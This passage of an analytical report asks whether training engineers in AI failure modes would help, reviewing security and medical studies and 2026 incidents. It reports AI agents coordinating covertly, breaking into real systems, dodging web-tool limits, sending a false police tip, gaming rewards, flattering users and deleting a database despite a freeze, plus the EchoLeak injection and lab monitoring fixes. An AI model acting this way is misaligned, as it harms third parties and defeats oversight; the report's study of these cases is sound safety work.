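Reminders don't work for everyone, either. In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) gave a similar password task to 76 freelancers. In three of the four conditions, the developers used an assistant rigged to recommend MD5, an outdated hashing method that is unsafe for passwords. Prompts about security, warnings about the assistant's suggestions and official guidelines all made developers more aware of security. But 32% of those notified about the insecure recommendation still accepted a weak solution, mistakenly believing it was secure and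 often expressing confidence in it.

Unlike a reminder, a lesson might have given those developers a reason to believe the warning, such as the fact that attackers can test billions of MD5 guesses a second. Similarly, a reviewer who sees the note "the agent changed an expected answer" may approve the change unless they know that agents sometimes do this to make a failing test pass. The experiment did not test whether the developers doubted the warning, though, and some of the 32% may simply have wanted to finish.

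### A checklist and a mock siege in Estonia

Both password experiments lasted only one task. *OWASP Secure Coding Practices Checklist and Training* (Šmarjov, 2020) followed real software for longer, at a technology company with about 300 software engineers and operations in Estonia. The company paid outside hackers to report flaws in its web application. Šmarjov traced those reports to 78 development projects and compared projects that had used a security checklist or a trained leader with those that had not.

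The checklist had 202 requirements and came from OWASP, a software security non-profit. For the training, teams of developers defended small virtual networks against staged attacks, the kind of hands-on practice that worked better than lectures in the research on workplace injuries.

| Projects | Number | With at least one reported flaw | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the checklist | 45 | 10 | 22% |
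| Did not complete it | 33 | 15 | 45% |
| Leader had taken the training | 50 | 12 | 24% |
| Leader had not taken it | 28 | 13 | 46% |

On this measure, the checklist and the training did about equally well. The shares in the table show that a flaw was about twice as likely without the checklist, and also about twice as likely without a trained leader. Šmarjov writes that it was 2.92 and 2.74 times as likely, respectively, but those figures are odds ratios.

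Among the 25 projects with a reported flaw, those that had completed the checklist had less severe flaws and cost the company less in rewards to hackers. Projects with trained leaders did not differ significantly from the rest on either measure, but a comparison of 12 projects with 13 could easily miss a moderate benefit.

Nobody assigned the checklist or the training at random. A team that works through 202 requirements may be more careful than others, or have a less pressing deadline, and would then have produced fewer flaws even without the checklist. Šmarjov did not check whether teams had met the requirements they ticked. Hackers also had more time to find flaws in projects that had been in use longer, and the comparison did not adjust for this. If those older projects were also less likely to have a checklist, the checklist would look more effective than it was.

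The figures for whole teams are even harder to interpret. In one of Šmarjov's statistical models, each additional trained developer was associated with 0.58 more flaws per project, while a higher proportion of trained developers was associated with fewer. Šmarjov attributes this to larger teams writing more code and so making more mistakes, however well trained they are. That is reasonable, but it also shows how easy it is to mistake differences between projects for effects of training.

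The clearest result for training concerns only each project's leader, who helped make sure the team completed its checks. If the effect is real, it supports training a security champion in each team at least as much as it supports training everyone.

### When programmers get good advice and don't use it

Cowgill, Dell’Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, ran a much larger experiment on a problem close to distribution shift. They asked about 400 machine learning engineers to write programs that predicted people's mathematics scores from personal details like those on a job application. Most of the engineers were taking a university bootcamp, and the rest were freelancers. Each program made predictions for 20,000 new people.

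The researchers randomly divided the engineers into four main groups. The control group trained its programs on data with a realistic flaw: the people in it were not a fair sample of the population. A second group got data without that flaw. The other two groups got the flawed data and a non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased, and one of them also got a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for an unrepresentative sample.

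Most of the bias in the predictions came from the flawed data, so giving engineers better data reduced it. About a third of the benefit came from engineers putting more effort into their programs when they had better data. A company that can fix its data might therefore gain more from doing so than from teaching engineers to work around the flaws. For the email sorter described earlier, that would mean collecting and labelling messages from the phone app before launch.

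The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mainly by reducing scattered errors. It did little to reduce the systematic bias it warned about. The engineers may just have worked more carefully after reading it, without knowing how to fix the bias.

The technical paper did explain how to reduce bias. Engineers who understood it reduced the bias in their programs, but most did not follow the advice, and their programs performed worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. Good results for a minority can be hard to see in an average like this. In an invented example, if a quarter of engineers followed the advice and cut their errors by 40%, while the rest made 10% more, total errors would fall by only 2.5%.

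The engineers who understood the paper may already have been better programmers, so their success doesn't show what would happen if everybody understood it. A paper is also a weak form of teaching, because readers don't practise the method or get feedback on their first attempt. The experiment is good evidence against sending engineers a document about distribution shift and assuming they will use it, but weaker evidence against a course in which they correct a flawed dataset themselves.

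General principles may have even less effect than technical advice. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, presented 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with 11 ethical dilemmas. About half of each group saw the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, and were told it was central to their fictional employer's culture. The others were told only that the company had strong ethical standards. The code made no significant difference to the answers on any dilemma.

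The study was too small to rule out a modest effect. On a dilemma that split the professionals evenly, the two groups would have had to differ by roughly 20 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. The study also measured what people said they would do, and they may find it harder to act on their principles in front of a manager than to state them in a questionnaire.

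One dilemma asked whether participants would write software that evades a test, as in the Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars reduced their emissions only when they detected an official test. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal after the questionnaire had agreed to write the software, compared with 12 of the 44 who didn't mention it. Only one of the 105 professionals mentioned the scandal, and 42 had agreed to write the software.

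McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may make better decisions if they can connect their own choices to well-known cases. A course on AI failures could apply this promising idea by describing an actual agent that rewrote a test, instead of stating that models sometimes game their goals. But the researchers did not choose which participants knew about the scandal. Students who follow such news may already care more about ethics, and those who refused to write the software may have been more inclined to mention the scandal afterwards.

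### Doctors who had learned to question AI

The evidence so far concerns people writing software. Engineers also have to catch mistakes in a model's output, and automation bias makes that harder. Some of the most direct evidence on whether trained people resist this bias comes from medicine.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in summer 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

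The doctors who received sound recommendations averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (margin of error about 8 to 20). The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

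The 14-point loss is an average over all six cases, only three of which contained planted errors. If the errors lowered scores only in those three cases, the loss there was about 28 points. The participants were qualified doctors who could use other diagnostic resources, and their course lasted 20 hours, compared with eight for a one-day training.

The trial shows that trained people remain vulnerable, but it can't show whether the course helped, because everyone took it. The course prevented nearly half of the damage if untrained doctors would have lost 25 points, but none if they would also have lost 14. To find out, researchers would have to give flawed advice to both trained and untrained doctors.

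An earlier trial has the same gap. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* covers 58 doctors, also in Pakistan, who had all received AI training. Those who could consult a language model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those who had only conventional resources. The two groups differed only in their access to the model, so the result doesn't measure the effect of training, although the researchers concluded that it underscored the need for AI education.

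In the same trial, the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who could use it, so some doctors must have made the opposite mistake of failing to ask for good advice or to make full use of it. According to Medical Economics, an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA argued that this may be a general pattern, in which AI that consistently does better than people alone also does better than people and AI together.

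A course that makes people more suspicious of AI could therefore lead them to accept fewer of its mistakes but reject more of its good work. Suppose an agent makes 100 changes to a program, 10 of them bad, and a reviewer rejects 30 at random. On average, the reviewer stops three bad changes and 27 good ones. If the course leads the same reviewer to reject 50 at random, the averages rise to five bad changes and 45 good ones. The reviewer now catches 50% of the bad changes instead of 30%, but is no better at telling good changes from bad.

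Real reviewers do better than chance, but the same distortion can affect any trial that counts only the errors people catch. The Pakistani trial had an advantage here because it planted errors in the advice given to only some of the doctors. The doctors who got only sound advice showed how well people can do when they are right to trust the model. For the same reason, a trial of failure-mode training for engineers would need to include both good and bad changes.

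### From writing code to reviewing it

The medical trials are useful partly because software engineers increasingly do a similar job. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) compared developers who learned their trade before, during and after the spread of AI tools, and found that their thinking about security appears to have shifted from writing code to reviewing it. Kharma's training mainly changed how developers asked for code. No known trial has tested whether trained engineers find more failures than untrained ones in code that an AI has already written.

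Research on how people review code is not encouraging. Braz and Bacchelli, cited by Kharma and colleagues, found that developers rarely focus on security when they review code. Before their larger experiment, Yardim and colleagues ran a laboratory study with 21 computer science students. Eleven stressed the importance of checking an AI assistant's answers. Only two checked every piece of code before using it, and most of the others copied at least some code without assessing it.

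Many of these students already believed in checking, so they didn't need a lecture on why they should do it. Like the security courses that improved people's attitudes much more than their behaviour, a course that persuades engineers to distrust AI code may do little to change how they work. Engineers would probably gain more from practising a specific check, such as comparing each edited test with the original request.

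Using an AI assistant may also give developers false confidence, which would make them less likely to check their code. In an experiment by Perry and colleagues with 47 people, those with an assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. Yardim and colleagues report that the participants who distrusted the assistant and wrote precise prompts had fewer flaws in their code. However, nobody assigned them to distrust it, and they may have known more about security.

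Other experiments had results more favorable to AI assistants. Sandoval and colleagues tested 58 people on a C programming task and found that the rate of critical security flaws among AI users was no more than 10% above that of the control group. Asare and colleagues found that using GitHub's assistant was associated with more secure solutions on harder tasks but made no difference on easy ones. All three experiments used assistants from 2023 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of how secure a current model's code is. They are more useful as a reminder that blanket distrust would sometimes have led developers to reject help that made their programs safer.

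## What staff noticed in the AI labs' 2026 incidents

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accounts of incidents in which their own models attacked or misused real systems. Both companies described what employees saw and decided, so readers can look for points where staff knowledge could have changed the outcome. Most of the people involved seem to have been researchers or security staff at a leading lab, and most of the models were being tested without the safeguards in customers' versions. The incidents are therefore better evidence of how hard these failures are to recognise than of what a programmer at an ordinary company would do.

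### Three sightings before the Hugging Face intrusion

On 12 May, during a training run, one of OpenAI's agents needed a file it could not reach. It left a note in a shared software store asking any other agent to upload the file. Other agents found the note and added their own, using the store as a message board. OpenAI's technical report shows that staff came across the agents' activity three times before the agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July.

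| Date | What staff saw | What they did | Days before the intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Let the evaluation continue, according to Constantin | About 46 |
| 27 June | A security alert, which they traced to agents using the board during a hacking test | Advised that the test did not have to stop | 14 |
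| 5 July | Signs that an intruder had taken administrator control of the store | Took the store offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July | 6 |

The leaders of the July response either did not know about the message board or did not see why it mattered. Rebuilding the store also cleared the board, as OpenAI acknowledges, and so removed the most visible sign of the underlying problem from the live system. The agents had built a new board by 8 July.

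OpenAI was also slow to connect the intrusion with its own models. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. It found evidence against its agents only on 20 July, after a new security alert the day before. Making the connection on 17 July could not have prevented the intrusion, which had ended on 13 July, but it might have protected one of OpenAI's research clusters, where agents gained administrator access on 19 July.

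### Could training have changed the decisions?

The decision on 27 June is the best evidence that training would have helped. The responders had traced the alert to the right test and found the message board, so they had the evidence and a chance to act, but they seem to have misjudged what the evidence meant. That is understandable, because the test measured whether a model could find and exploit security flaws, and an agent that scans a network during such a test at first seems to be doing its job. Someone who had studied specification gaming might have asked whether the agents were still working on the problem they had been given, since agents with separate tasks had little legitimate reason to exchange messages.

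Training might also have helped whoever set up the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and the test's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. An engineer who knew that impossible tasks encourage cheating could have removed the doubtful ones or given agents a way to report a broken task. But removing them could weaken the test, because measuring a model's limits requires some tasks that no earlier model has solved.

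The events of 5 July suggest instead that people at OpenAI had the knowledge but it did not reach the leaders who needed it. One team had seen the message board in May, and the on-call responders had identified it in June. The leaders lacked a fact about one of their own servers, which no general course could have included. They might have found it in a shared, searchable record of odd model behaviour. OpenAI also knew about reward hacking in general. A decade earlier, it had published an example of an agent that kept collecting the same targets in a boat-racing game instead of finishing the race.

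Some of the evidence would have been clear to almost any employee who read it. One agent that came across the message board wrote in its reasoning that it was seeing "multi-agent coordination, clearly infrastructure hacking". But OpenAI was not running its chain-of-thought monitors on these tests, so nothing brought such passages to anyone's attention, and a course on how AI models fail would not have done so either.

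Both explanations can be right, because they fit different dates. Training seems most likely to have helped on 27 June, and better communication on 5 July. The May sighting could support either explanation, because OpenAI did not say in August how the team had interpreted it or whether the team had warned anyone.

A better decision might not have prevented the intrusion. Stopping the June test would have ended that run, but agents in other runs had been getting onto the internet since May. On 5 July the responders closed the routes they had found, but the agents soon found another. If the leaders had known that agents were cooperating across runs, they might have kept the tests suspended, as OpenAI did after 20 July.

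OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and in the accompanying post, published the same day, that they "should have". With the second wording, OpenAI comes close to admitting that it already had enough evidence to act.

### An open connection that nobody tested

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. All three happened during hacking exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing company. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the test machines connected to the internet.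 The models attacked real organisations as if they were part of the exercise. In the most serious incident, a model got into a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data.

Before Anthropic's staff began their review on 23 July, neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed any of the three incidents, the earliest of which dated from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed them either. Anthropic's staff stopped all hacking tests on the day the review began and had identified the three incidents by the next day.

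Anthropic reported in September that its review had missed a fourth incident, from January, because the first search overlooked a set of transcripts. Staff found them in August while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluator. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. So the first three incidents came to light because another company had disclosed an attack, and the fourth because METR was about to examine the records. No employee became suspicious during the tests themselves.

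Staff could not realistically have found the incidents by reading transcripts. The first three incidents involved only six of the 141,006 runs, so an engineer who read 100 transcripts at random would have had about a 0.4% chance of seeing one. Each of the runs contained at least 10 hours of the model's work. An engineer could much more easily have tested the connection before an exercise began, by trying to open an outside website from the test machine.

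A course might have taught someone to make that check instead of trusting a partner's description. But when two companies share a project, each can easily assume the other has checked. Software that prevents the exercise from starting while the connection is open would work even if both companies forgot. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the settings before every evaluation, keep the test machine off the internet by default, and confirm that each task can be solved.

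The company also now advises testers to write a boundary as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") rather than as a claim about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). If the claim is false, the model may conclude that the real internet is part of the simulation, whereas the instruction still applies. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had made clear which systems were in scope. Wording boundaries this way is easy to teach and useful to any engineer who writes instructions for an agent.

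Anthropic's experts also misjudged the incidents at first. In July they judged them to be closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, largely because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. By September, after more tests, they concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that the models had been reckless. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

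Automated monitors can make the same mistake. One type of monitor that Anthropic ran on the transcripts afterwards missed the incident that most worried the company, because it accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated. A course could teach reviewers to compare a model's explanation with what it actually did. But the people who made this mistake in July were among those who know Claude best, and they were working quickly to disclose the incidents. A day of teaching may not help other engineers much in similar conditions.

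### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Some of Anthropic's later cases began with ordinary tasks rather than specialised work like the hacking tests. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour on real websites and servers. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the hacking tests.

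In one automated test, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. It landed on a page about an unsolved murder and used the police tip form to falsely report that it might have seen someone near the scene. Its instructions prohibited it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

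The model sent the tip on 18 July. Philadelphia police learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The delay did little damage because the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to them, but Anthropic had no control over how the website handled the tip.

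The best opportunity to prevent this incident came before the test started, when somebody wrote the instructions. That person had clearly thought about harm and listed several kinds. But a list of forbidden actions will probably miss something when a model can visit any page on the internet, and many harmless-looking forms deliver text to a real person. An engineer who expected the list to be incomplete could have let the model read pages without submitting anything, or given it copies of pages to practise on. Product engineers make this kind of decision whenever they connect an agent to the web, so this case is more relevant to them than the hacking tests.

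A course for the person who wrote the instructions would have shortened the delay less than checking what the model did, because nobody can recognise a problem until a person or a monitor looks at the model's actions. Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

According to a Korean-language summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), Anthropic thinks that test instructions with clear targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of these failures. It also relies on alignment training and automated filters, because people give models vague tasks every day. A company can teach its own engineers to write tighter instructions, but it can't teach every customer to do so.

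### Warnings that reviewers dismissed

Reviewers at Anthropic had a much better chance to catch a problem in the company's training environments. Each environment gives a model a task and scores its work. Anthropic says that by spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than its systems could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, and a person had to decide whether each flag was right.

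In April Anthropic froze all changes to these environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and incorrect settings, and it reinstated them only after they were fixed. Some flawed environments had stayed in training longer than they should have because reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

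This is the strongest case for training among the labs' incidents. The reviewers saw the warning and had the authority to decide on it, and removing a flawed environment would have stopped the model from learning from it, but they failed to recognise the flaw. Anthropic has not explained why they were wrong, and the remedy depends on the reason. If they did not know what an exploitable scoring rule looks like, they needed to practise on examples that earlier reviewers had misjudged. If most of the flags they saw were false alarms, they may have learned to expect another one, and a more precise monitor would help more than a course.

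Anthropic chose to tighten the criteria for dismissing a warning, and expects to work more closely with the people who own the environments to make the monitors more precise. A rule of this kind can achieve as much as teaching. In an invented example (Anthropic has not published its own error rate), reviewers wrongly dismiss 18 of 90 correct warnings, or 20%. A course that halved their error rate would reduce that to nine. Requiring a second reviewer to agree to each dismissal would reduce it to about four, if the two reviewers' mistakes were independent. In practice, both reviewers might well make the same mistakes, and the second review would take extra time.

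It is also unclear how much harm came from dismissing the warnings. In August Anthropic suspected that flaws in its training environments had contributed to the attacks on real organisations. In September it reported that it had found no single root cause for the models' biased reasoning. Such reasoning appeared in some training transcripts but did not become more common as training went on. Better reviews would have removed some bad environments sooner, but nobody has shown that they would have prevented an incident.

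### What the labs changed

The two companies' remedies still leave some decisions to people.

| Remedy | Example | What staff still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | OpenAI restricts outbound connections from its research systems to approved destinations | Decide which connections to approve |
| Monitoring | Anthropic blocks attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person | Work out what the alert means |
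| Paging | OpenAI calls staff at any hour about the most severe alerts | Pause the activity unless they can show that the alert is false |
| Re-certification | Anthropic reviews every repaired training environment before using it again | Find flaws that the monitors miss |
| Reassignment | Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work | Learn the new work |

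Isolation has the clearest link to an incident. Anthropic believes its four attacks on real organisations would not have happened if the test machines had been cut off from the internet as intended. Isolation was not enough at OpenAI, where the agents used previously unknown flaws. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors all internal model use that involves tools.

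Monitoring can give people a chance to notice what they would otherwise miss. In tests after the attacks, Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in them. The filters on one of its public models would have blocked the three attacks it studied closely, and those in its coding product would have blocked two. Like OpenAI's check of its own monitors, these tests had the benefit of hindsight.

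The labs also worked on the models themselves. In a simulated version of one attack, Claude Mythos 5 would take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. OpenAI found that running its models with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure during the hacking test more than a hundredfold. These differences are far larger than any that trials have found from training people. However, both companies measured them in tests, and a 30% rate still leaves many harmful actions for people and monitors to catch.

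Unlike the other measures, the move of 150 engineers began before Anthropic knew about the attacks. The company started its security effort in early April, and most of the teams had met their targets by early summer. The work strengthened many internal systems but missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, because nobody had told the staff to look there.

The reassignment also suggests that a lack of staff time is not why the labs announced no course. If each of the 150 engineers spent two months on the work, or about 40 working days, the total was about 6,000 days, enough for 6,000 people to take a one-day course. The reassigned engineers presumably learned a good deal from the work, which may be the closest thing to failure-mode training in either company's plans. Anthropic has not reported whether the engineers noticed more problems after returning to their products.

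### Why the absence of a course proves little

The action plans the two companies published in August do not include a general course for staff. OpenAI's plan covers containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published a week earlier, set similar priorities.

OpenAI's later announcements have the same emphasis. Its *Safety* news page lists Control Room, a tool introduced on 9 November for tracking and stopping AI workloads. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published on 18 November, has headings on sandboxes, alignment tests, monitoring, misuse and incident response, but none on teaching staff.

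After serious failures, the two labs, both with a great deal of expertise, turned first to isolation and monitoring, in line with the hospital ranking of remedies. But neither lab compared these measures with a course, so their choices don't show how well a course would have worked.

A company may also train its staff without mentioning it in a plan written after an incident. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* lists regular staff training among the security controls in the framework that OpenAI published in May. This is probably ordinary security training, since it is listed next to encryption and multi-factor authentication. If OpenAI was already providing it, it did not prevent the intrusion two months later, but we can't infer from this whether a course on how agents cheat would have.

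Another possible reason is that recommending staff learn to recognise failures can sound like blaming them, so investigators may prefer to leave it out of postmortems, the companies' accounts of what went wrong. Anthropic said it was following "a blameless postmortem culture", in which investigators look for weaknesses in the system and avoid blaming individuals. This approach also makes postmortems less useful for judging training, because they rarely describe what a particular person knew when making a decision.

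Several of the remedies also depend on some teaching, even if it isn't called a course. OpenAI's employees have to learn the new escalation rules, and Anthropic's reviewers the tighter criteria, before they can apply them. Companies may consider such briefings too routine to announce.

Outside investigators could find out more about what staff knew. In November OpenAI announced that four organisations would assess its safety work from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols that provide for discussions with employees. An assessor could ask the team that saw the agents' messages in May how they interpreted them and whom they told.

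## Failures in shipped products and whether an engineer could have prevented them

Failures in shipped products are closer to what most engineers face than the labs' testing incidents are, and several companies have described their own in detail. Many had ordinary software causes, which a course on how AI models fail would not teach engineers to find.

### Ordinary software faults

The best count of failures comes from Google and is older than today's chatbots. *How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) reviewed outages in one of the company's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines, a chain of programs that keeps collecting data and training models on it. Most of the outages, 60 of 96 according to Huyen's (2022) notes for a Stanford course, had little to do with machine learning. Typical causes were scheduler errors and programs that combined data from several sources incorrectly.

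*Demystifying ML in Production*, by the Google engineer McGlohon (2021), gives different figures for the same study, with 30% of failures "inherent to ML" and 40% inherent to distributed systems, which spread work over many computers. In both versions, machine learning caused well under half of the failures. If a course helped only with the 36 machine-learning failures among Huyen's 96, it would prevent 0.9 incidents in the earlier invented example instead of 2.4.

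That may undervalue the course. Huyen argues that failures of learning can be more dangerous than ordinary ones because they are harder to detect. A crashed server produces an error message, but a model that starts giving bad answers keeps running. A count of outages probably misses some of these failures. Huyen also expects learning failures to make up a larger share of the total as companies get better tools for the ordinary part of the work. Google's pipeline also had no agent that could delete a customer's records, so its history doesn't include failures of that kind.

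Three ordinary infrastructure bugs made the answers from Anthropic's Claude worse in August and early September 2025. The first sent requests to the wrong servers, and in its worst hour it affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The second, a wrong setting on some servers, corrupted other answers. The third, a fault in the compiler that translates code for the chips, interfered with how the system picked each next word.

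On its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic says one of the bugs lasted from 5 August to 4 September and thanks users for detailed reports that helped staff find the causes. The software developer Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's explanation of why its staff were slow to find them. Its tests did not pick up the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

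So the engineers mainly lacked the chance to see the problem. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, thought Anthropic also seemed to lack unit tests, which are small automatic checks on individual pieces of code. If he was right, the company needed this standard software practice more than it needed to teach its engineers how models fail.

Anthropic also had the relevant expertise. Its head of reliability, Todd Underwood, had co-written the Google study and had warned four years earlier that model quality is hard to monitor, so the public notices many incidents first (Underwood, 2021). The public noticed first at Anthropic too. One well-informed manager doesn't test the effect of teaching every engineer, but the case shows that a company can have someone who knows about silent failures and still lack a monitor sensitive enough to catch them.

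### Changes that passed every check

Anthropic promised more sensitive tests after those bugs. About six months later, customers again noticed a decline before staff could reproduce it. This time the cause was in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, not in the servers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes in March and April 2026.

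| Change | Dates | Days | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to cut delays | 4 March to 7 April | 34 | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| Deleting old reasoning from idle sessions, to cut costs and delays | 26 March to 10 April | 15 | A bug kept deleting it on every turn |
| An instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | 4 | The quality of the code fell |

The bug in the middle row made the agent forget why it had made earlier edits. It got past several human and automated code reviews, two kinds of software test, automated verification and the staff's own use of the product. It affected only sessions left idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments hid it from the staff looking for it. Someone who had studied specification gaming and prompt injection would have been no better prepared to find it, because it was a programming mistake in a place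 where several systems met.

Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty change. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and the older Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging for automated review, but Anthropic already knew which change to examine and does not report how often the reviewer flags harmless changes.

A trained engineer would have had a better chance of preventing the problem caused by an instruction to write less, which limited the agent to 25 words between actions and 100 in most final answers. Weeks of internal testing showed no harm. Investigators later removed lines from the agent's instructions one at a time, ran a broader set of tests, and found that this instruction lowered the score on one of them by 3%. A course can easily teach that a sentence about style may change how well a model works, and an engineer who had learned this might have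 asked for the broader tests before release.

A change to standing instructions had caused a more conspicuous failure at xAI in May 2025, when the company's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*). Anthropic now runs broad tests on every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, so its engineers no longer have to remember that such changes can cause failures.

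The reduction in reasoning was a different kind of mistake. Staff knew it would make the agent slightly less capable, and they told users about it. But they misjudged what customers wanted, and reversed the decision after complaints. Anthropic also plans to have more of its staff use exactly the version the public gets. According to InfoQ (2026), internal use caught none of the three problems because the staff and public versions differed.

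### When the test rewards the same mistake

The product failure that best fits a lesson on specification gaming involved OpenAI's GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. An update released on 24 and 25 April 2025 made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

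OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives a tentative explanation. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users gave a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

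Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The results were good, but these trials measure things like thumbs-up ratings and which answers people prefer, so a model that had learned to please users would probably do well. Someone who understood specification gaming could have pointed out that the trial had the same weakness as the training, so a good result was weak evidence that the update was safe.

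Some of the experienced model designers who tried the model by hand reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the testers did not name it explicitly, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The company's launch process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI chose its favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

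An ordinary product engineer probably would not have done better than these specialists by reporting another impression. But an engineer who suspected sycophancy could have written 20 messages that each contained a confident mistake and counted how often the old and new versions agreed with the mistake. If the count had gone from two to nine (both numbers are invented), the people deciding on the launch would have had a figure to weigh against the user trial. This test takes an afternoon and no special access, but someone has to recognize that what feels off is sycophancy.

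OpenAI recovered quickly, changing the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and starting to restore the old version the next day. It also promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when metrics look good. The second promise matters most for anyone with a vague but correct suspicion, because it gives decision-makers a reason to listen.

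### What the assistant could reach

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a well-documented case of prompt injection in a shipped product. Copilot is an office assistant that can draw on a company's emails, files and chats. Security researchers at Aim Labs found that one specially written email could make it reveal private information to an outsider, without any employee clicking on anything. They told Microsoft in January 2025, and a fix was in place by June. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*.

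Willison had already seen the general pattern behind EchoLeak in a dozen products (*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, 2025). Private data is at risk when one system can read it, takes in text from strangers and can send information out. An engineer can learn this rule in a minute and check a design against it before anyone writes code.

But Microsoft's engineers evidently knew about the danger, since they had built a filter to detect injected instructions. Reddy and Gujral report in *EchoLeak* that the attack evaded this filter and other protections. The engineers also had less freedom than the rule suggests, because an office assistant that couldn't read emails or private files would be of little use. An engineer at a customer's company couldn't have repaired Copilot, but could have blocked its access to the most sensitive files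 so that a successful attack would expose less.

Replit's coding agent, which is sold to people who may not be programmers, had access it did not need. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with it. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and, according to SaaStr's account, had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

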